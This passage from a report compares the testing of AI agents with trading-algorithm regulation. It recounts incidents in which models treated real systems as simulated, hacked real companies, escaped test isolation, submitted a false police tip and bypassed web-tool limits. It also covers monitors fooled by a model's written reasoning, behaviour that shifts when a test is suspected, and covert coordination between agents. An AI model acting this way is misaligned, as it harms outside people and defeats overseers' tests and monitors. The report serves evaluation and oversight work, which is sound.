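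The evidence is most detailed for Mythos 5. Researchers took the results the model had received from outside systems during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the results as real in its written reasoning in only 1% of cases, while it had described them as part of a simulation in 72% and ignored the question in the rest. Testing only whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from fake ones would therefore have given a misleadingly good result.

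The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said, or at least considered, that it was real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every run, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

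Reminders of which systems were in scope soon became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The original run lasted almost 1,900 steps, so a warning at the start might have done little.

The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When researchers reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 6% of the time. A tester who had seen only the original run would have overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

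Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, evade oversight or coordinate with other agents in any of the four incidents. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate. Even without concealment, the behaviour was not easy to detect. An automated monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half.

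### Other tests and real websites

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. This was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time, but no longer is. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

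Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. An error by a testing partner had given the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies. OpenAI's test environment was isolated, but several models broke out of it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

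Models also took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents.

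One of Claude's submissions was a false tip about an unsolved murder, sent to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The tip went to a spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. A more convincing tip could have misdirected an investigation in that time.

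Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Enforcing and monitoring separation

Article 7 of the EU's RTS 6 requires trading firms to keep testing separate from live trading, and Knight Capital's 2011 loss from test data left in a live system shows why. AI developers need the same separation, and they need to enforce it outside the model, because telling a model that it has no internet access does not remove the access.

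One way to enforce it is to block all outside connections by default. Before each run, the tester can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. During the run, a separate program can watch for unexpected connections. None of these measures requires knowing what the model intends or believes. Anthropic says it has since introduced monitors that halt a run when a model probes the boundary of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

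An AI agent is harder to contain than a trading algorithm, because it may look for a way out. Anthropic gave its models simulated software tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 15%, while Claude Mythos 5.1 never did. Testers therefore need to check that the boundary holds against an agent trying to cross it, as well as that the settings are correct.

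They also need searchable records for when separation fails. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs but missed a set in which the models also had internet access. That set included the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January but wasn't found until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Responsibility can be unclear when one company builds the environment and another supplies the model. In trading, RTS 6 makes the trading firm responsible. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

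### When a model recognises a test

Even a completely separate environment may give misleading results if the agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. A trading algorithm with fixed code and settings sends the same orders whenever it receives the same inputs. Someone could program it to detect a test environment, but a reviewer could find that instruction in the code. An AI agent can work out from small clues that it is being tested, even if nobody programmed it to.

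A simple calculation shows how this affects the results. Let p be the share of test runs in which the agent thinks it is in a test, and q the share of live runs in which it thinks so. Let h₁ be the rate of harmful actions when the agent thinks it is in a test, and h₀ the rate when it does not. If nothing else differs between the test and live use, then

harm rate in tests − harm rate in live use = (p − q) × (h₁ − h₀)

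The table uses invented numbers, with p at 80% and q at 10%.

| Effect of suspecting a test | h₁ | h₀ | Harm rate in tests | Harm rate in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behaves better | 5% | 30% | 10% | 27.5% |
| Agent behaves worse | 30% | 5% | 25% | 7.5% |

Real models have shown signs of both effects. According to Upstox, an Indian broker that also publishes news, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic called the effect "moderate" and did not think it hid important problems. For an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the company withheld the full results of one set of tests. The model had often said the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic doubted that its behaviour was representative, according to a 2025 system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

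The cybersecurity tests provide evidence against this. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that the models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In all of these harmful runs, the model had indicated that it thought at least part of the situation was fake, so each model thought so in at least that percentage of its runs.

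It is less clear whether this belief caused the harm. Mythos 5 may have decided that the setting was fake because that let it continue with its task. In reruns of the original incident, hints that the system was real changed what the model said much more than what it did, although an explicit statement that it was real did change its behaviour. The harm rates may also be too high, because the program running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour.

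A model's answers can also depend on who it is told will read them. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about its actions during the incident, it acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time. The rate rose to 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

Models can also mistake live use for a test. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulated environments may make models too quick to conclude that they are in a simulation. If a model believes this equally often in tests and in live use, p equals q and the test predicts its live behaviour. But a model that behaves recklessly in simulations would then be just as reckless in the real world.

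### Realistic tests without full internet access

Fully separating tests from the real world prevents outside harm but makes the tests less realistic. An agent cut off from the internet may notice that websites are missing or that nobody answers its messages. Developers also cannot learn how it handles real websites, where the problems in Anthropic's October report arose. Cutting off live access was a sensible response, but a developer that never restores it will learn about such problems only from its users.

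There are several options between full separation and open internet access. Suppose a company wants to test an agent that buys office supplies.

| Option | What the agent deals with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded services | Saved copies of suppliers' websites | Nothing responds to a message or an order |
| Simulated services | Invented suppliers that reply and negotiate | The agent may notice that they are fake |
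| Limited live trial | A few real suppliers that have agreed to take part, with a small budget | Real harm is possible, and rare problems may not appear |

Recorded services work much like a market replay and suit questions such as whether the agent reads prices correctly.

Simulated services can respond to an agent and let a developer test dangerous behaviour safely. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, including the message board with other agents' attack notes. None of the current Claude models it tested attacked the simulated platform. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat on tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. The exercise can therefore detect a model that is willing to attack, but a model that held back might have done so only because it suspected a test.

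Making such simulations convincing is difficult. Anthropic notes that a language model writes the simulated people's messages, and that they may read that way. Testers could measure how convincing a simulation is by mixing its records with records of real use and checking how well a model can tell them apart. But Mythos 5 judged evidence very differently in the middle of a task than when it saw each piece alone, so testers should also run this check partway through long tasks.

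A limited live trial resembles the controlled deployment that EU rules require for trading algorithms. The company would let the agent contact only approved suppliers, cap its spending and have a person approve any action that is hard to reverse. It should enforce these limits outside the model and tell the suppliers whom to call if something goes wrong. The UK institute's test gave the model real internet access but did not keep it within the intended scope.

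Small trials are unlikely to detect rare failures. If an agent completes 300 independent trials without causing harm, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, it would cause harm in about 1,000 of every 100,000 orders. The company could raise the spending limit gradually and keep monitoring at each stage, since an agent that behaves well with a $50 budget may act differently with $50,000.

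## What the cases share, and what tests of interacting AI agents could take from them

The table shows what each of six measures could have done about each of five failures, assuming the measure was well designed and properly used. "Prevent" means the measure could have revealed or blocked the failure before serious harm, "limit" means it could have reduced the harm, and "trace" means it could only have helped investigators afterwards. For the AI teams, "pre-trade control" means any automatic check outside the agents that can block an action.

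| Failure | Conformance test | Isolated test | Interaction test | Pre-trade control | Kill functionality or circuit breaker | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | – | Prevent | Not needed | Prevent | Limit | Trace |
| Citigroup, 2022 | – | Prevent | Not needed | Prevent | Limit | Trace |
| Flash crash, 2010 | – | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit | Trace |
| Learned high prices | – | – | Limit | – | – | Trace |
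| Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams | – | – | Prevent | Limit | – | Trace, in part |

Conformance tests would not have helped in any of the five cases, because the problem was never a badly formed message. This partly reflects the choice of cases, since an algorithm that fails its conformance test doesn't reach the market and so cannot cause a famous failure.

An isolated test could have prevented the Knight and Citigroup losses only if it had covered every server and system that handled an order. Adding other traders would have made the test more expensive without revealing more about the fault. Knight's pre-trade control is harder to classify, because the usual limits on price and size would have let its small child orders through. A check comparing child orders with their parent order would have blocked nearly all of them. A capital threshold would have acted later and only limited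 the loss.

The row for the 2010 crash is the most debatable. A market replay would not have shown how resales could speed up the fund's selling. But a tester could have fed the algorithm invented data with ten times the usual volume, seen it sell ten times as fast, and set a minimum duration for the sale. That would have slowed the fund's sales, but other traders made over 95% of the sales in the steepest minutes, so we can't say it would have prevented the crash. An interaction test might have revealed the feedback between resales and the fund's selling, but its estimate of the damage would have depended on how accurately it simulated both the share and futures markets.

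If pricing programs learn to charge high prices, an interaction test would show this before they go into use. The rating is only "limit" because the programs can adapt to new partners after the test, and a firm that discovers the problem earns more by not fixing it. With registration, researchers would at least have known which German petrol stations used pricing software, instead of having to infer it.

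The owner of an AI team could have tested the whole team and then changed its structure or rejected its program. Srinivasan and colleagues cite Naumov and Tao (2025), who studied a different form of the problem and also concluded that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility. An automatic check could block a program that misses too many sepsis cases, but only if somebody has thought to measure missed cases. Identifiers would show which agent wrote each part, but that helps less when the failure is a check that no agent made. Reid and colleagues describe a related problem, diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions together cause harm that investigators can attribute only to the group.

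Knight, Citigroup and the owner of a team of AI agents could each have assembled everything that failed and tested it together. Nobody could have done that for the 2010 crash or for competing sellers' programs. This difference affects which measures carry over to AI agents.

### Measures worth adopting

A small live trial with preset caps puts an agent among real counterparties with real stakes, while limiting what the trial can cost. An agent capped at 300 orders of at most $50 each can spend no more than $15,000, though it could do other kinds of harm through its messages. The EU's trading rules don't specify what a company must observe before it raises the caps, so the company should decide this in advance. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever results it gets.

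Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation could assess a general-purpose agent somewhat like an apprentice, building up evidence over time, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. They add that a person must remain accountable, since an AI system cannot answer for its actions as an employee can. Where possible, a trial should include agents from at least two companies, because some harm appears only once competitors use similar software, as happened at the German petrol stations.

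Limits enforced outside the agent work whatever the cause of a bad action. An agent's promises are harder to limit than trading orders, but a platform can partly solve this by accepting commitments only through a form. Reid and colleagues recommend such structured handoffs, in which agents exchange fixed fields instead of free text. If a purchasing agent can commit to a purchase only by entering a product, quantity, price and delivery date, the platform can reject any commitment above $500.

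The platform's terms would have to state that promises made elsewhere are not binding. Two companies may also interpret a field differently. For example, one may take "deadline" to mean the day the goods leave the warehouse and the other the day they arrive. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that companies agree on definitions and that both agents confirm the terms before a deal becomes final.

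The platform must apply the limit when an agent commits to a deal. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company lets its agent spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the figure to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new one. If an agent can create other agents, the limit must also cover their combined spending. Otherwise an agent with a $500 limit could start ten helpers with $500 each, much as Citigroup's basket got past a limit that applied to each order separately.

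A platform can also pause all its agents when their combined activity passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the threshold on use of a shared resource so that agents cannot game it. China's experience with its circuit breaker in 2016 supports this advice, though the American halts of March 2020 suggest that a public threshold can also work. Because hidden thresholds make it harder for companies to prepare for a pause, a platform could publish how a pause works and hide only the exact trigger.

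An identifier that links each action to a responsible party shortens investigations and lets a platform stop one agent without stopping the others, as Indian exchanges can do with a single algorithm. The identifier should also include the agent's version. But a platform cannot enforce a ban if the owner can re-register the agent under a new name.

Retesting after material changes carries over easily to AI agents. The European regulator's list of changes would need to cover an agent's model, instructions, tools and permissions, and should also cover changes in the other agents. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes a test in a marketplace with a handful of rivals. Six months later, dozens of agents compete for scarce slots and have adapted their strategies, so the result is out of date even if the booking agent has not changed. A platform could require new tests once a new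 type of agent accounts for, say, a tenth of all transactions. Owners of older agents would then have to retest them because of other companies' decisions, so the platform should probably share the cost.

In joint rehearsals, companies test their agents together before the agents meet in live use. Reid and colleagues propose that companies make participation a condition of using a shared platform and that all the participants see the results. If a company doesn't know which agents its own will meet, it can build plausible substitutes, including copies of its own agent, but the results then depend on its guesses.

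India's mock trading sessions show that a rehearsal can end up checking only who took part. To avoid this, organisers need to choose an outcome to measure, such as the prices customers pay, and run the session with and without each agent. Companies may still submit simplified agents to protect their secrets, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises the rehearsal. The platform can look for both problems by comparing how agents behave in the rehearsal and in live use. Agents could also learn to coordinate during a long rehearsal, so organisers should delete whatever the agents learned in it.

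### Practices to avoid

A customer learns very little from a certificate that a process exists. Knight's chief executive signed one less than five months before the firm's router failed. The equivalent for AI agents would be a statement that a company has an evaluation policy and follows it. Customers would learn more from a list of the failures that testers looked for and how often each occurred. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the guidance on when to release an agent covers how often it violates constraints and how complete its records are, as well as whether it succeeds.

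EU trading firms can choose the only environment in which they test their algorithms, so nobody can compare their results. Companies testing AI agents should not have that freedom. A platform could require every agent to face the same simulated counterparties and let companies add their own tests. It would need to keep some of the counterparties secret and replace them regularly, because otherwise developers would tune their agents to pass.

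Warnings that people can click through offer weak protection, as the Citigroup trader's 711 messages showed. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, compares frequent approval requests from agents with a known attack in which the attacker sends a user so many login requests that the user eventually approves one. An agent that keeps asking for permission can have the same effect without any attacker. The post mentions "flight plans", which let a user approve a series of actions in advance. The user then gets fewer requests and is more likely to notice an unexpected one.

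Some actions still need human approval, especially those that are hard to reverse. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for reviewers, tracking how long they spend on each request, and planting known errors among the requests. If a reviewer approves 18 of 20 planted errors, the company learns that its approval step catches few errors.

Some British trading firms relied only on their vendors' tests, and a company that buys an agent should not do the same. The vendor may know the model much better than the customer does, so its results are a sensible starting point. But the customer chooses the instructions, tools and permissions, and may connect the agent to others that the vendor never tested. Thousands of customers may also depend on the same vendor's test, and a problem it misses would then affect them all.

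The stress tests that the EU requires of trading firms vary only the volume of activity. Stress tests for interacting AI agents should vary other conditions too. Reid and colleagues suggest introducing faults, such as missing agents, late replies, corrupted messages and tools that return conflicting results. A platform might handle twice its usual traffic but fail when one agent stops replying and several others keep repeating their requests.

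### The cost of testing agents together

Suppose a marketplace has 20 types of agent, and the operator wants to know how each type behaves with every other type and with copies of itself. There are 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 possible pairs and 1,540 possible groups of three.

One run of each pairing would reveal very little, because an AI agent can act differently each time. If a pairing fails in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

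| What the operator tests | Combinations | Total runs | Further runs if one type changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each type alone | 20 | 6,000 | 300 |
| Every pairing | 210 | 63,000 | 6,000 |
| Every group of three | 1,540 | 462,000 | 63,000 |

A change to one type affects 20 pairings, so it requires 6,000 more runs. If all 20 types changed once a month on different days, the operator would need 120,000 runs a month, compared with 63,000 for one full round if they all changed on the same day. A marketplace could nearly halve its testing by fixing a monthly release date, although urgent security fixes could not always wait.

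The total number of tokens depends on how long each run lasts. Paliskara and colleagues ran teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that used an average of about 46 million tokens per scenario. If a run with two agents used a tenth of that, 63,000 runs would use about 290 billion tokens.

Even 63,000 runs would not establish that every pairing is below the 1% limit. If all 210 pairings failed exactly 1% of the time, about ten would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident that every pairing is below the limit, the operator would need about 830 runs without a failure for each one, or 174,000 runs. The runs must also be independent and represent live use. Repeating one negotiation 300 times measures the failure rate only for that negotiation, so the operator has to vary the tasks.

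The operator can run fewer tests by sampling pairings at random, in proportion to how often they occur in live use. Then 300 runs without a failure are enough to put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate of the average encounter, however many types of agent there are. But sampling can miss a rare, dangerous pairing. A pairing that accounts for one encounter in 1,000 has a 74% chance of never appearing in those 300 runs, even if it fails every time.

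A two-stage plan would be a reasonable compromise. The operator first runs every pairing ten times, which takes 2,100 runs and has a 95% chance of catching any given pairing that fails at least 26% of the time. It then brings the 20 pairings that are most common or could do the most damage up to 300 runs each. The total is 7,900 runs, about an eighth of the full programme. The other 190 pairings could still fail fairly often, so the marketplace should give them lower spending caps until it has tested them further.

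Certificates should state these limits. A useful certificate for a purchasing agent might cover one version, with a $500 spending cap, paired with each of six named types of supplier agent, and give the number of runs and failures for each pairing. It should specify which controls were active and when the certificate expires. A platform can enforce a certificate this narrow by blocking or capping the combinations it doesn't cover. A customer could reasonably object that it excludes most of the situations the agent will meet, but a broader certificate would not make those situations any safer.

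### Who could run each measure

The comparison with trading depends on someone being able to set rules for all the agents and pause them, as a trading venue can. Reid and colleagues divide uses of AI agents into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds all the agents involved.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as with a team of coding agents inside a company. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules that they agree among themselves or that a platform sets. In an open environment, agents meet on the internet with no central authority, and any common standards are voluntary. The table applies these tiers to the measures above.

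| Measure | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small live trials | The owner | Each owner, under the platform's rules | Each owner, for its own agent |
| Limits outside the agent | The owner | The owner and the platform | Each owner, for its own agent |
| Identifiers | The owner | The platform or a shared identity service | Only organisations that adopt a voluntary standard |
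| Retests | The owner | The owner, when the rules require it | Each owner, against assumed counterparties |
| Joint rehearsals | The owner | The platform or the members together | Volunteers only |
| A pause for everyone | The owner | The platform | Nobody |

A stock exchange fits the middle tier, so its rules transfer best to marketplaces and business platforms. Even there they transfer imperfectly, because if one platform pauses its agents, their owners may continue on another, as traders could when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares in 2010.

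An organisation may also misjudge its tier. A company that controls all its customer-service agents may think they deal only with people. If a customer sends an agent to ask for a refund, the company's agents are interacting with one it doesn't control and may not recognise.

A platform that sees every message also learns less than an exchange that sees every order. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents can hide coordination in messages that look exactly like harmless ones, even to an observer who reads every message. A platform should therefore monitor outcomes, such as prices that rise together, as well as messages.

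Some harm is harder to undo outside a market. Exchanges could cancel trades after the 2010 crash, and a platform can make deals similarly reversible by delaying payment for a day so that owners have time to object. But if an agent sends a customer's medical records to another company, nobody can reliably take them back, so checking the action beforehand matters more than pausing afterward.

The gaps are widest in open environments. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought operators together to arrange a shared pause, and it is unclear whether an operator that triggered one would be legally protected. Counting participants is also difficult. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could link them to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 90 agents per person. A rule that gives each agent an equal say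 or quota would therefore favour whoever registers the most.

An organisation can stay out of the open tier. It can restrict its agents to platforms with common rules, or give an agent that deals with strangers a very narrow job, such as answering questions from a product catalogue. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile. This makes agents less useful, but the organisation can enforce it without anyone else's cooperation.

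### Proposals for agent identity

Standards bodies have done more visible work on identifiers than on the other measures. NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) lists open questions, including which information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be permanent or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke the digital keys that prove it.

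*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The project may lead to a demonstration of how existing standards could work for agents. It is not binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators and purchasing rules.

An AI agent could have both a permanent link to its owner and a temporary identifier for each running copy. British trading venues keep a similar two-part record, which identifies the person or algorithm that made an investment decision and the one that carried it out. With both the link and the identifier, investigators could tell two copies of an agent apart and still know who is responsible for both.

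NIST's August post takes a similar position on responsibility, saying that agents need their own identifiers and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. Many people instead share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. Existing standards provide much of what agents inside a company need. Consumers' agents are harder to handle, because a shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself.

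Another proposal, Sharif's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, defines an agent's identity as a credential that others can verify and that belongs to one copy of the agent. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a naming service for finding agents and a way to withdraw their permissions consistently across communication systems. In *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector*, McConvey (2026) reported that several identity organisations are working on verification and human approval for agents. One of them is GLEIF, which oversees the codes that identify companies in financial transactions.

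Forkast (2026) reported that no single standard had won formal approval by mid-2026. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the US government also had no unified way to identify agents across its agencies.

Payments are further ahead. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop and the banks involved can see that an agent made the purchase. This resembles Germany's rule that traders must flag orders from algorithms, and it works because a card network can set conditions for everyone who uses it.

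Open environments have no such network. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with the early difficulty of securing websites, which eased after the non-profit service Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. No widely trusted organisation does this for agents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because no central service stays in contact with everyone who might accept it. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, but an agent that runs for months must keep renewing them. Even after an owner discovers that its agent has been misbehaving, strangers may keep accepting the agent's credential until it expires.
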